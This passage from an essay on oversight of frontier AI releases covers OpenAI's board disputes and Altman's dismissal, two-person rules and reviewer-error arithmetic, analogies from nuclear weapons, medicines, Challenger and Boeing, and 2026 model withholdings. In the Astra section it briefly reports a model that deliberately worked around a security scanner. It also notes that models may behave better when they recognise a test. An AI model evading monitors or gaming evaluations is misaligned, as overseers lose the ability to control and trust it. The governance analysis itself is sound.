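The Wall Street Journal described a second episode from the winter of 2022 in a March 2025 extract from its reporter Keach Hagey's book about Altman. OpenAI's directors were discussing three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, and Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

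This could have been an honest mistake, since a chief executive with several features under review might lose track of which ones had passed. Either way, the directors would have discussed the release believing that a safety check had taken place, and a director who accepted the statement without question would never have learned otherwise.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, which it announced on 6 November. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, said in a video deposition shown in court in May 2026 that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. She said she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

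*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites Murati's testimony for the conversation and The New Yorker for the model's name.

Witnesses and lawyers have disagreed about whether the review took place. Murati said she made sure the model went through the board anyway, according to a summary by AI Directory. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, also testified that Altman had misstated the lawyers' advice, but she connected it with a launch in India and may have conflated two episodes.

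Murati's account is probably the most reliable on this point, because she was handling the release. It is also less damaging to OpenAI than Molo's, though she now runs a competing AI company and might be expected to give a more damaging one. If she is right, the check worked only because an executive senior enough to question the chief executive chose to call the lawyer.

Murati complained that Altman had attributed to the lawyers an answer they had not given about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed its own review. The question may have been a fair one, since the model was a variant of one the board had already reviewed and the companies never published their thresholds. That uncertainty was a reason to ask the lawyers or the safety board.

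### How the directors found out

Management reported none of this to the directors. According to the Journal, they learned about the Indian test when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning the test, according to Windows Central's summary. Toner discovered the truth about the GPT-4 features by asking for documents. TechCrunch reported from the trial that Altman also failed to tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT in November 2022. Someone on the team testing GPT-4 was worried enough to tell a director that the directors should try the model themselves.

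The directors had ample legal power over all these releases, including the power to forbid the Indian test or postpone ChatGPT, but they heard about each only after users had the product. They also could not rely on assurances that a review had taken place. McCauley testified that the board's main way of overseeing the business "was being called into question" because it could not trust the information it received.

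A board that has stopped believing its executive can demand better reports, but those reports still come from the executive. It can also appoint its own staff to check them, which OpenAI's directors had not done, or it can replace the executive. A series of disputes about release approvals, none of them disastrous, therefore turned into a dispute about who should run the company.

### The dismissal and the return

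Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters. In autumn 2023 he held weeks of secret discussions with three other directors, according to *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, The New Yorker, 2026). When they asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo, much of it drawn from material Murati had given him, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The New Yorker also reported that Sutskever's memos accused Altman of deceiving executives and directors about internal safety protocols.

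On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The four were a majority of the six-member board. The other two members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whom they also removed from the board. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reconstructs the following days from the trial exhibits.

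Microsoft had almost no warning before the announcement the next day, which said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no example and did not mention India, GPT-4 or the Deployment Safety Board.

Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the directors. Employees also had a direct financial interest, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at a reported $86 billion. On Sunday the directors appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. They said Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no details.

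Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, although she had helped start the process that removed Altman. She had texted him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She later testified that staff, not Microsoft, had organised the letter, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*.

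On Monday Sutskever signed too. He told the court in 2026 that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). The other three directors still had enough votes to keep Altman out, but hardly anyone would work for the chief executive they had chosen.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. According to Laird's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* (2023), Microsoft had a non-voting seat by the end of the month. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

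### What the law firm found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Isaac (2024) reported in March that the investigation was nearly over and that Murati had taken concerns about Altman to the old board before it dismissed him. OpenAI announced the outcome the next day. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

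The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders, completing an inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also said they had not expected to destabilise the company.

OpenAI published only a summary of these findings, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale assessed the Indian test or the GPT-4 features. The finding about safety also seems to conflict with TechCrunch's trial coverage, which described the test as one of the "red flags" that led to the dismissal.

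The two accounts can be reconciled. A director can think GPT-4 Turbo is safe and still find it intolerable that the chief executive misreports whether it needs a safety review. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern in Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The directors do not seem to have dismissed him to stop a dangerous model, but they had lost trust in him partly over safety approvals, which a reader could not tell from OpenAI's summary.

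The later testimony also needs to be read with some caution. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyers used the episode to argue that even OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman. They therefore had reason to emphasise the most damaging details. The former directors who testified were also defending the most criticised decision of their careers.

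### Whether the power failed or the directors misused it

The events of November 2023 can be read as showing that the board never had real power. The directors' vote to remove Altman was valid, and their successors' lawyers agreed that they were entitled to hold it. No court overturned the vote, and no shareholder could outvote the directors because the nonprofit controlled the company. They still lost within days to Microsoft and the staff, who had no formal say. Microsoft could hire the staff, who stood to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI collapsed. McCauley's testimony supports this reading. She said the board reversed course once employees sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the status quo.

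On the other reading, the directors had enough power and wasted it. They asked hundreds of people to accept the loss of a popular chief executive and a large payout, and gave only one vague sentence to justify it. They had not made sure that Murati, their interim chief executive, would defend the decision. According to Toner, Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner's remark is an admission that the plan depended on support the directors had not secured.

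The directors kept quiet partly because, as Toner said in a 2024 interview, they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he got any hint of what was coming. A full explanation might also have exposed the executives who had confided in them. These reasons justify secrecy before the vote much better than secrecy after it. By Saturday Altman knew everything he needed to fight back, while the staff still knew almost nothing. The directors could have described the Indian test or the unapproved GPT-4 features without revealing that Murati had complained.

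Better preparation would probably have won the directors more time and the support of some staff. It is much less certain that it would have kept Altman out, because Microsoft's offer and the tender offer would have been there however well the directors explained themselves. Their mistakes help explain why the board lost so fast, but not why a board with a clear legal majority needed a public relations campaign at all. The first reading explains that more convincingly.

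Both readings are about dismissing a chief executive, which is far more drastic than delaying a model. No director tried to hold back GPT-4 Turbo. If Fellgate's board told its chief executive to wait a month before launching Heron, the staff would keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares, and few would threaten to resign. A narrow power to delay could therefore survive pressure that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

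But such an order restrains a chief executive only if they believe that ignoring it could bring consequences, usually dismissal. After November 2023, Altman and every new OpenAI director knew that an attempt to dismiss him had failed, as did the directors on the committee that can now halt releases.

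## Two-person rules and separation of duties

An engineer at Anthropic who needs access to a model's weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and have a second person approve the request on the spot. The permission expires after a limited time. Anthropic described this system in a May 2025 report on its stricter security measures. OpenAI also lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights.

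Both companies use a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to each approve an action before it can happen. People often confuse this with separation of duties, which divides a process so that no single person or unit both does the work and approves it. In a bank, for instance, the clerk who enters a payment can't also approve it.

A two-person rule mostly protects against a slip or a rogue act by an individual, while separation of duties protects against people's tendency to go easy on their own work. Fellgate could have either without the other. It would have a two-person rule if the heads of product and sales both had to sign off Heron, but both want the launch. If a risk officer outside the product team signed alone, the duties would be separated, but one person's mistake could still release a dangerous model.

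### What already takes two people

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI. It compared the practice to vaults that open only with two people's keys, and to review rules in manufacturing, food, medical devices and finance. Anthropic wanted developers to use two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to the most important systems, and anyone who needed access would have to ask a colleague.

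In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to combine required approval for access to model weights with mandatory review of production code, the software that runs its live systems. Without that review, an engineer could quietly rewrite the access software and reach the weights without anyone's permission.

The measures in the May 2025 report were a little narrower. For the code repositories that held weights and security software, Anthropic required extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on each one. It used its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes and save time. It still had "exceptions and bypasses" to clear up. The security standard behind these measures did not cover threats from employees who already had access to the weights or could request it, so two-party control was mainly a defence against someone who had taken over a single employee's account.

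The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes a stricter two-person rule for companies that want to withstand the most capable governments' spies. Two people would have to approve any operation on the model weights, and one of them would have to be a specially vetted custodian. Technology would enforce the rule, for example by splitting a secret key so that neither person holds all of it. The draft takes its definition of the rule from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. NIST also advises organisations to weigh the risks of the rule where safety depends on an immediate response.

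### Whether releases get the same treatment

Most frontier AI developers have no published rule requiring two people to approve a model release. OpenAI's chief executive can approve a release alone. Anthropic comes closer to a two-person rule because its approval process involves two officers. Most other developers have not published enough to show whether they require a second approver.

Putting a model online may well take two engineers, since Anthropic's 2023 two-person principle also covers deployment systems. But the second engineer would only check that the command was genuine and authorised. Someone else would decide whether Heron's residual risk was acceptable.

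The difference has two decent justifications. A thief who copies the weights keeps them permanently, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. It is also much easier to judge whether a colleague has a legitimate reason to open a file than whether a model might help someone make a weapon. The first reason does not apply when a company publishes weights for download, because anyone can then copy the files that the two-person rule protected from theft. The second is a reason to choose a well-informed second person rather than to do without one.

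At least one developer, Anthropic, foresees restrictions on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". These would keep insiders from getting around the company's rules on using its own models, and would apply once AI could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The restrictions are among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, and they cover internal use rather than the approval of releases.

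### How much a second reviewer helps

Suppose Heron is too dangerous to release, and a reviewer with a veto misses the danger with probability m. If m is 0.2, one dangerous release in five gets through. If a second, equally good reviewer also has a veto, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both miss the danger with probability m², which is 0.04, or one in 25.

Reviewers' mistakes usually do have something to do with each other, because the reviewers read the same file and work for the same company. The correlation r measures how closely their errors go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). The probability that both miss the danger is then

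m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the chance that two independent reviewers both slip. The second adds the chance that they slip for a shared reason. With m = 0.2, the total is 0.04 at r = 0, 0.12 at r = 0.5 and 0.2 at r = 1, where Fellgate is paying for a second reviewer who adds no protection.

If somebody drops page 41 from the summary, both reviewers will probably miss the gap in Heron's monitoring, however capable they are, so r is close to 1 for that mistake. Automated review has a similar weakness. If Claude writes and reviews the same code, it may well overlook its own mistakes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which collects fifty older checks from law, engineering and public life, compares one model checking another to a case that rests on a single witness.

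A second reviewer can make things worse if each relies on the other to read the file properly. Suppose both read less carefully as a result, and each one's chance of missing the danger, m, rises from 0.2 to 0.35. If the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.5, both would miss the danger about 24% of the time, compared with 20% for one careful reviewer working alone.

The calculation so far assumes that every objection stops the release. At r = 0.5, at least one reviewer objects to 88% of dangerous releases. If the chief executive overrules the reviewers in half of those cases, 44% of dangerous releases go ahead despite an objection. Including the 12% that neither reviewer caught, 56% go ahead in total.

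If there were only one reviewer and the chief executive overruled that reviewer half the time, 60% of dangerous releases would get through, so the second reviewer hardly helps. A single reviewer with a binding veto would let through only 20%. If Fellgate could either add a second adviser or give the first a binding veto, the veto would be far better. Even with two reviewers, overruling more than about one objection in eleven would let through more dangerous releases than a single reviewer with a binding veto would.

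This assumes that the chief executive overrules objections at random, which may be unfair. Someone who mostly overruled mistaken objections would do much less damage. But a person who is eager to launch may not be able to tell which objections are mistaken.

### What vetoes cost

Reviewers also block releases that would have been safe. If either of two reviewers can veto a release, and each independently blocks 10% of safe releases, together they block 19%, since both approve only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

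The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) they compared hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with "polyarchies", in which any one of several people can approve it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) they added committees, which can set the number of votes an approval needs. The table applies their idea to Heron, with the error rates above and on the assumption that mistakes are independent.

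| Rule | Dangerous release gets through | Safe release blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two can approve | 36% | 1% |
| Both of two must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |

If Fellgate's chief executive could take Heron to the compliance department after the risk officer had refused to approve it, approval from either reviewer would be enough to release the model, a rule no company would adopt deliberately. The chance of a dangerous release would then be almost twice as high as with one reviewer.

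A majority vote of three reviewers does better than one reviewer on both counts, which is a good argument for a small committee. The advantage depends on finding three competent people who make different mistakes. If all three rely on the same summary, they are not much better than one.

Whether the extra blocked releases are worth it depends on how common and how harmful dangerous models are. Suppose five models out of every hundred are dangerous. Going from one reviewer to two independent vetoes would stop 0.8 more of them on average and block 8.6 more safe ones, or about 11 safe models for each extra dangerous one. That is worth it if blocking usually means a few weeks' delay and the danger is a biological attack, but probably not if the danger is a chatbot that flatters its users.

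Nobody has published measured error rates for the people who approve frontier models, so these numbers are only illustrations. The table assumes that reviewers want to find problems and have the power to enforce their objections. Other industries have decades of experience with reviewers who lack that motivation or power.

### Nuclear weapons and the president's order

The best-known two-person rule protects nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force uses it so that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. Missile silos enforce the rule physically by placing the two keys needed for a launch too far apart for one person to turn both in time (The President and the Bomb, *Two-man rule*).

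American two-person safety rules require both people to be present and able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task they are doing. A Fellgate executive who cannot follow the biology on page 41 would not qualify as the second person by that standard.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons does not cover the decision to use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority over that decision to a 1948 policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to follow only legal orders, but they might have very little time to judge whether an order is legal.

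The two-person rule therefore makes it hard for a rogue officer to fire a missile, but does almost nothing to stop a president who gives a terrible order. OpenAI's rules for weights and releases follow the same pattern. The usual defence of the president's authority is that an incoming attack might leave only minutes to respond. That defence doesn't apply to Fellgate's chief executive, because the Heron launch could be moved to Thursday.

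### The Qualified Person who certifies medicines

Drug manufacturers in the European Union cannot sell any batch of a medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it, even if the medicine has been on sale for years. Directive 2001/83/EC requires the Qualified Person to have a relevant degree and practical experience, and to confirm in a register that the company made and checked the batch in line with the law and the medicine's authorisation.

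The company normally employs its Qualified Person, who in that respect is no more independent than Anthropic's RSO. But the law prohibits the company from selling a batch without the Qualified Person's signature, and the company cannot amend the directive at will. National authorities can discipline or suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties, which gives that person a reason to cite when resisting pressure from a manager.

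The law also makes it harder to replace someone who refuses. A manufacturer must inform the regulator immediately if it replaces its Qualified Person unexpectedly. If Fellgate were subject to this rule, the chief executive could still dismiss the risk officer, but would have to explain the dismissal to an official and quickly find a qualified successor willing to sign.

One weakness of the system is that a manufacturer's licence holder with the right qualifications may act as the company's own Qualified Person, so the same individual can run a small business and certify its products. European manufacturing rules partly compensate by requiring the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other.

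Overall, the practice favours a single strong signature. One signatory whom the company legally needs probably gives better protection than two whom the chief executive can ignore.

### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the freezing weather forecast for the launch would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. They wanted NASA to wait until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest launch so far.

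NASA managers on the call criticised the evidence, but one said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for a break to talk among themselves, and two engineers again argued against launching. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat".

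Four executives, including Lund, decided to recommend a launch. The engineers had no vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later said he had refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice president signed it instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' opposition.

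Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the countdown poll as a model of a good veto, because one "no-go" is enough to hold the rocket. The veto works only if the person who sees the danger is the one who answers. Thiokol's managers answered for its engineers, and changed a no to a yes in about half an hour. The engineers had seen the danger, but their managers overruled them, and a third or fourth worried engineer would probably not have changed that.

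Lund told the commission that engineers normally had to prove a shuttle was ready to fly, but that this time they felt they had to prove it was not. They couldn't prove that with data from only a few cold launches. Fellgate's biologist would be in the same position if the chief executive asked for proof that an attacker would use several accounts. A veto is much more effective if the people who want the launch have to make the case for it.

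### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers approve some of their employers' work on its behalf. This makes some sense, because Boeing's engineers know a new Boeing aircraft better than almost any official could, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. On the 737 MAX, Boeing selected these employees, paid them and managed their unit.

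The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

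Boeing formally separated duties by having one employee design a system and another approve it for the regulator. But both depended on the company for their salaries and promotions and knew how badly it wanted the aircraft certified, so r in the calculation was high. People who had seen the evidence from the simulator test did not pass it on, which is arguably worse than a correlated mistake.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that "the checker must be someone else". That is broadly right, but moving the check outside the company is not enough. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In December 2020 Congress kept the system of delegation but gave the FAA a say in who could do the delegated work, and set penalties for companies that interfere with the people doing it.

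### Where the comparison fails

A Qualified Person answers a much easier question than Fellgate's risk officer. Before a company can sell a medicine, a regulator decides that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks and approves a specification, such as how much of the active ingredient a tablet must contain. The Qualified Person then checks whether each batch meets the specification. Two competent people with the same laboratory results should nearly always agree on whether it does.

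Usually, nobody outside the company has set the standard a frontier model must meet. OpenAI uses holistic judgment to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In its policy, Anthropic asks for strong arguments and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two honest reviewers could read all 400 of Heron's test results and disagree about whether six successes are acceptable. A law requiring a second signature would not create the missing standard, so it might only add another reviewer's opinion.

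Some parts of a release, though, can be checked as definitively as a batch of tablets. A second person could certify that the testers ran every test the framework promises, that the safeguards described in the file are switched on, and that the version going out on Tuesday is the one the testers examined. A signatory could refuse on any of these grounds without having to win an argument about acceptable risk. Fellgate would still need somebody to judge that risk, but that person would be judging the version due for release.

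AI developers also have fewer chances to learn how often their checks fail. A medicine factory may make hundreds of batches a year, while an AI developer releases a few major models, each different from the last. A reviewer who misses one danger in five could still have a clean record after ten releases if none of those models was dangerous.

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Both reviewers would then see the same misleading results, and adding a third reviewer would not help.

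Rosenbacke and colleagues present their examples as illustrations, not as evidence that a practice from another industry would work for AI. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The examples are still useful for showing how a check can fail while its paperwork looks fine, since people under pressure behave much the same in any industry.

### What makes a second signature independent

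The second signatory needs a separate reporting line. If Fellgate's risk officer reports to the chief executive, they have to defy their boss to refuse to sign. The Challenger commission criticised NASA because some safety staff worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, NASA now has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, verify its most safety-critical software.

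The same principle can apply lower in an organization. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run a single national project to build highly capable AI. The team that estimates the risk of catastrophe would be separate from the teams that manage that risk. A technical employee who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case. At Fellgate, this would let the biologist press the objection without confronting the chief executive in person.

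Separate pay also matters, because a risk officer with a large shareholding has a reason to want the launch. Anthropic applies financial restrictions when it chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in their reporting chain may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not have close personal ties to anyone at Anthropic.

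Anthropic's published rules for its RSO contain no such test, and the two co-founders who have held the job would almost certainly have failed it. An employee can never be as independent as an outsider, but Fellgate could reduce its risk officer's conflict of interest by paying in cash, setting the salary in advance and not tying the bonus to product targets. Outsiders can have financial conflicts too. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, and Andersen signed its accounts.

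The signatory also needs **direct access to the evidence**. This is probably the easiest way to make the two reviewers less likely to make the same mistake. If the chief executive reads the slide and the risk officer reads the test records, one bad summary is not enough to mislead them both. The risk officer should be able to call the biologist without asking a manager, and to order another test when the answer is unclear. The people at Thiokol who had the evidence spoke to NASA's middle managers, but the officials with the final say never heard from them.

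Finally, the officer who signs must not be **easy to replace**. A veto does little good if the chief executive can have someone more agreeable sign instead, as Thiokol reportedly did when McDonald would not sign. Fellgate could appoint its risk officer for a fixed term and let only the board remove the officer, with written reasons. It could also borrow from the medicine rules and hold any pending release until the successor had read the whole file, so that dismissing the officer would delay Heron.

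An officer with all four protections could block too many releases. Someone who is hard to remove, and who gets blamed for accidents but no credit for good releases, will tend to refuse whenever there is doubt. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge the officer on whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time, not on its outcome. That would help, and so would a written record of each refusal. Fellgate might also let its board overrule the officer, but based on the arithmetic, the board should probably do so only rarely.

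It is hard to know in advance whether a particular officer would refuse to sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an authority to stop a release is only "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. Fellgate's board could test it without waiting for a real emergency. Once or twice a year, it could have someone plant a serious flaw deep in a practice file and see whether the officer signs.

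## Releases delayed, narrowed or cancelled in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back frontier models on safety grounds in 2026 and published some of their reasons. Their accounts are the best public evidence of what happens when a model is too dangerous to launch as planned, but they contain much more information about the models than about the people who decided to hold them back.

### Claude Mythos Preview

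On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests, explains that attackers could use the same ability if anyone could buy access. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, according to the AI company WaveSpeed.

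In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept from the public altogether. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but Mowshowitz argued that releasing Mythos Preview would have given anyone with a credit card ways to attack nearly all the world's software.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold the model back. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from" the policy. Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It assessed cyberattacks separately. The policy would therefore probably have allowed a less cautious executive to approve the general release of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous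 to sell openly. However, no policy can foresee every danger, and Anthropic did act on one that its policy had missed.

The system card does not name whoever decided to withhold the model. But for the risks that the policy covers, it identifies the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) as the person who determined how the new model changed Anthropic's latest Risk Report. The card does not mention the chief executive at that step, so the RSO may decide alone when a model comes out between Risk Reports.

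Anthropic also set aside 24 hours, for the first time, to review a model's alignment before staff could use it widely, because it worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February. Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had taken some problematic actions. Late in its evaluation, it had also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. The review was useful, but 24 hours was evidently too short to find every important problem.

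Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most customers, but said in a separate risk report that its own staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. The company therefore benefited from a model that most competitors could not buy, though it does not seem to have published an estimate of the sales it gave up.

The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic also broke its own disclosure rule by missing the policy's deadline for discussing the new model's risks. Anthropic included that discussion in the system card on 7 April. If the post is right, Anthropic was late in explaining a cautious decision, which is much less serious than releasing a model without a review.

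### One model in two versions

In June Anthropic began selling much of what it had withheld, releasing a single new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

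If Fellgate did the same, forty vetted laboratories would get a version of Heron that discusses dangerous viruses, and everyone else would get one that refuses. The chief executive would no longer have to choose between a full launch and a month's delay. But somebody would also have to approve the safeguards on the public version, because an attacker who got past them would in effect have the laboratories' version. Anthropic judged that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, "though not impossible".

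Anthropic can also move that barrier with each new version. In September it let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. It also chose a wider safety margin while it improved its safeguards, because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. These settings determine what the public can do with the model, so they deserve the same scrutiny as the launch.

The arrangement has lasted, probably because Anthropic gives up little by keeping it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are still one underlying model. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The gap came from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, and most customers would hardly notice it. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the Mythos version, although US export controls interrupted access to an earlier Mythos model.

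Some observers suspect that Anthropic emphasises the danger to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions this suspicion but calls the split reasonable while security teams strengthen their defences. It also says that Anthropic weakened Fable 5's ability to help developers build technology that might compete with Anthropic's own. If so, a company can use the same kind of restriction to protect the public or its own business, and customers may struggle to tell which purpose it serves.

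### Astra's delay

OpenAI also paused models in the summer of 2026. One, which was designed for long tasks and which staff were already using, had worked around a security scanner, and its written reasoning showed that it was doing so deliberately. OpenAI paused internal use and rebuilt its safety system to judge whole sequences of actions, since each step could look acceptable on its own.

The slowdown of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, was more public. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI was applying a written rule, its framework's requirement for safeguards during development. It applied the rule before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

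OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the government had asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. In Astra's case, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

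Axios said OpenAI's delay of Astra might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would still eventually release the model.

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. A few days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed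 out that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public.

The slowdown was brief. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and said that the safeguards were now sufficient for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI had never given a public launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long it delayed the model. They also do not know whether commercial pressure shortened the delay, a possibility that The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had raised at the start.

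### What OpenAI changed before the launch

OpenAI had good evidence that Astra was dangerous. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In case Astra had seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

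OpenAI tested the safeguards with a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for help with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Because an attacker can try repeatedly, OpenAI also relies on software that screens for misuse and on stricter limits for suspicious accounts. Its monitors now use more context for high-risk users. This might catch someone who splits a request into pieces, as Fellgate's biologist did, but probably not someone who also uses several unconnected accounts.

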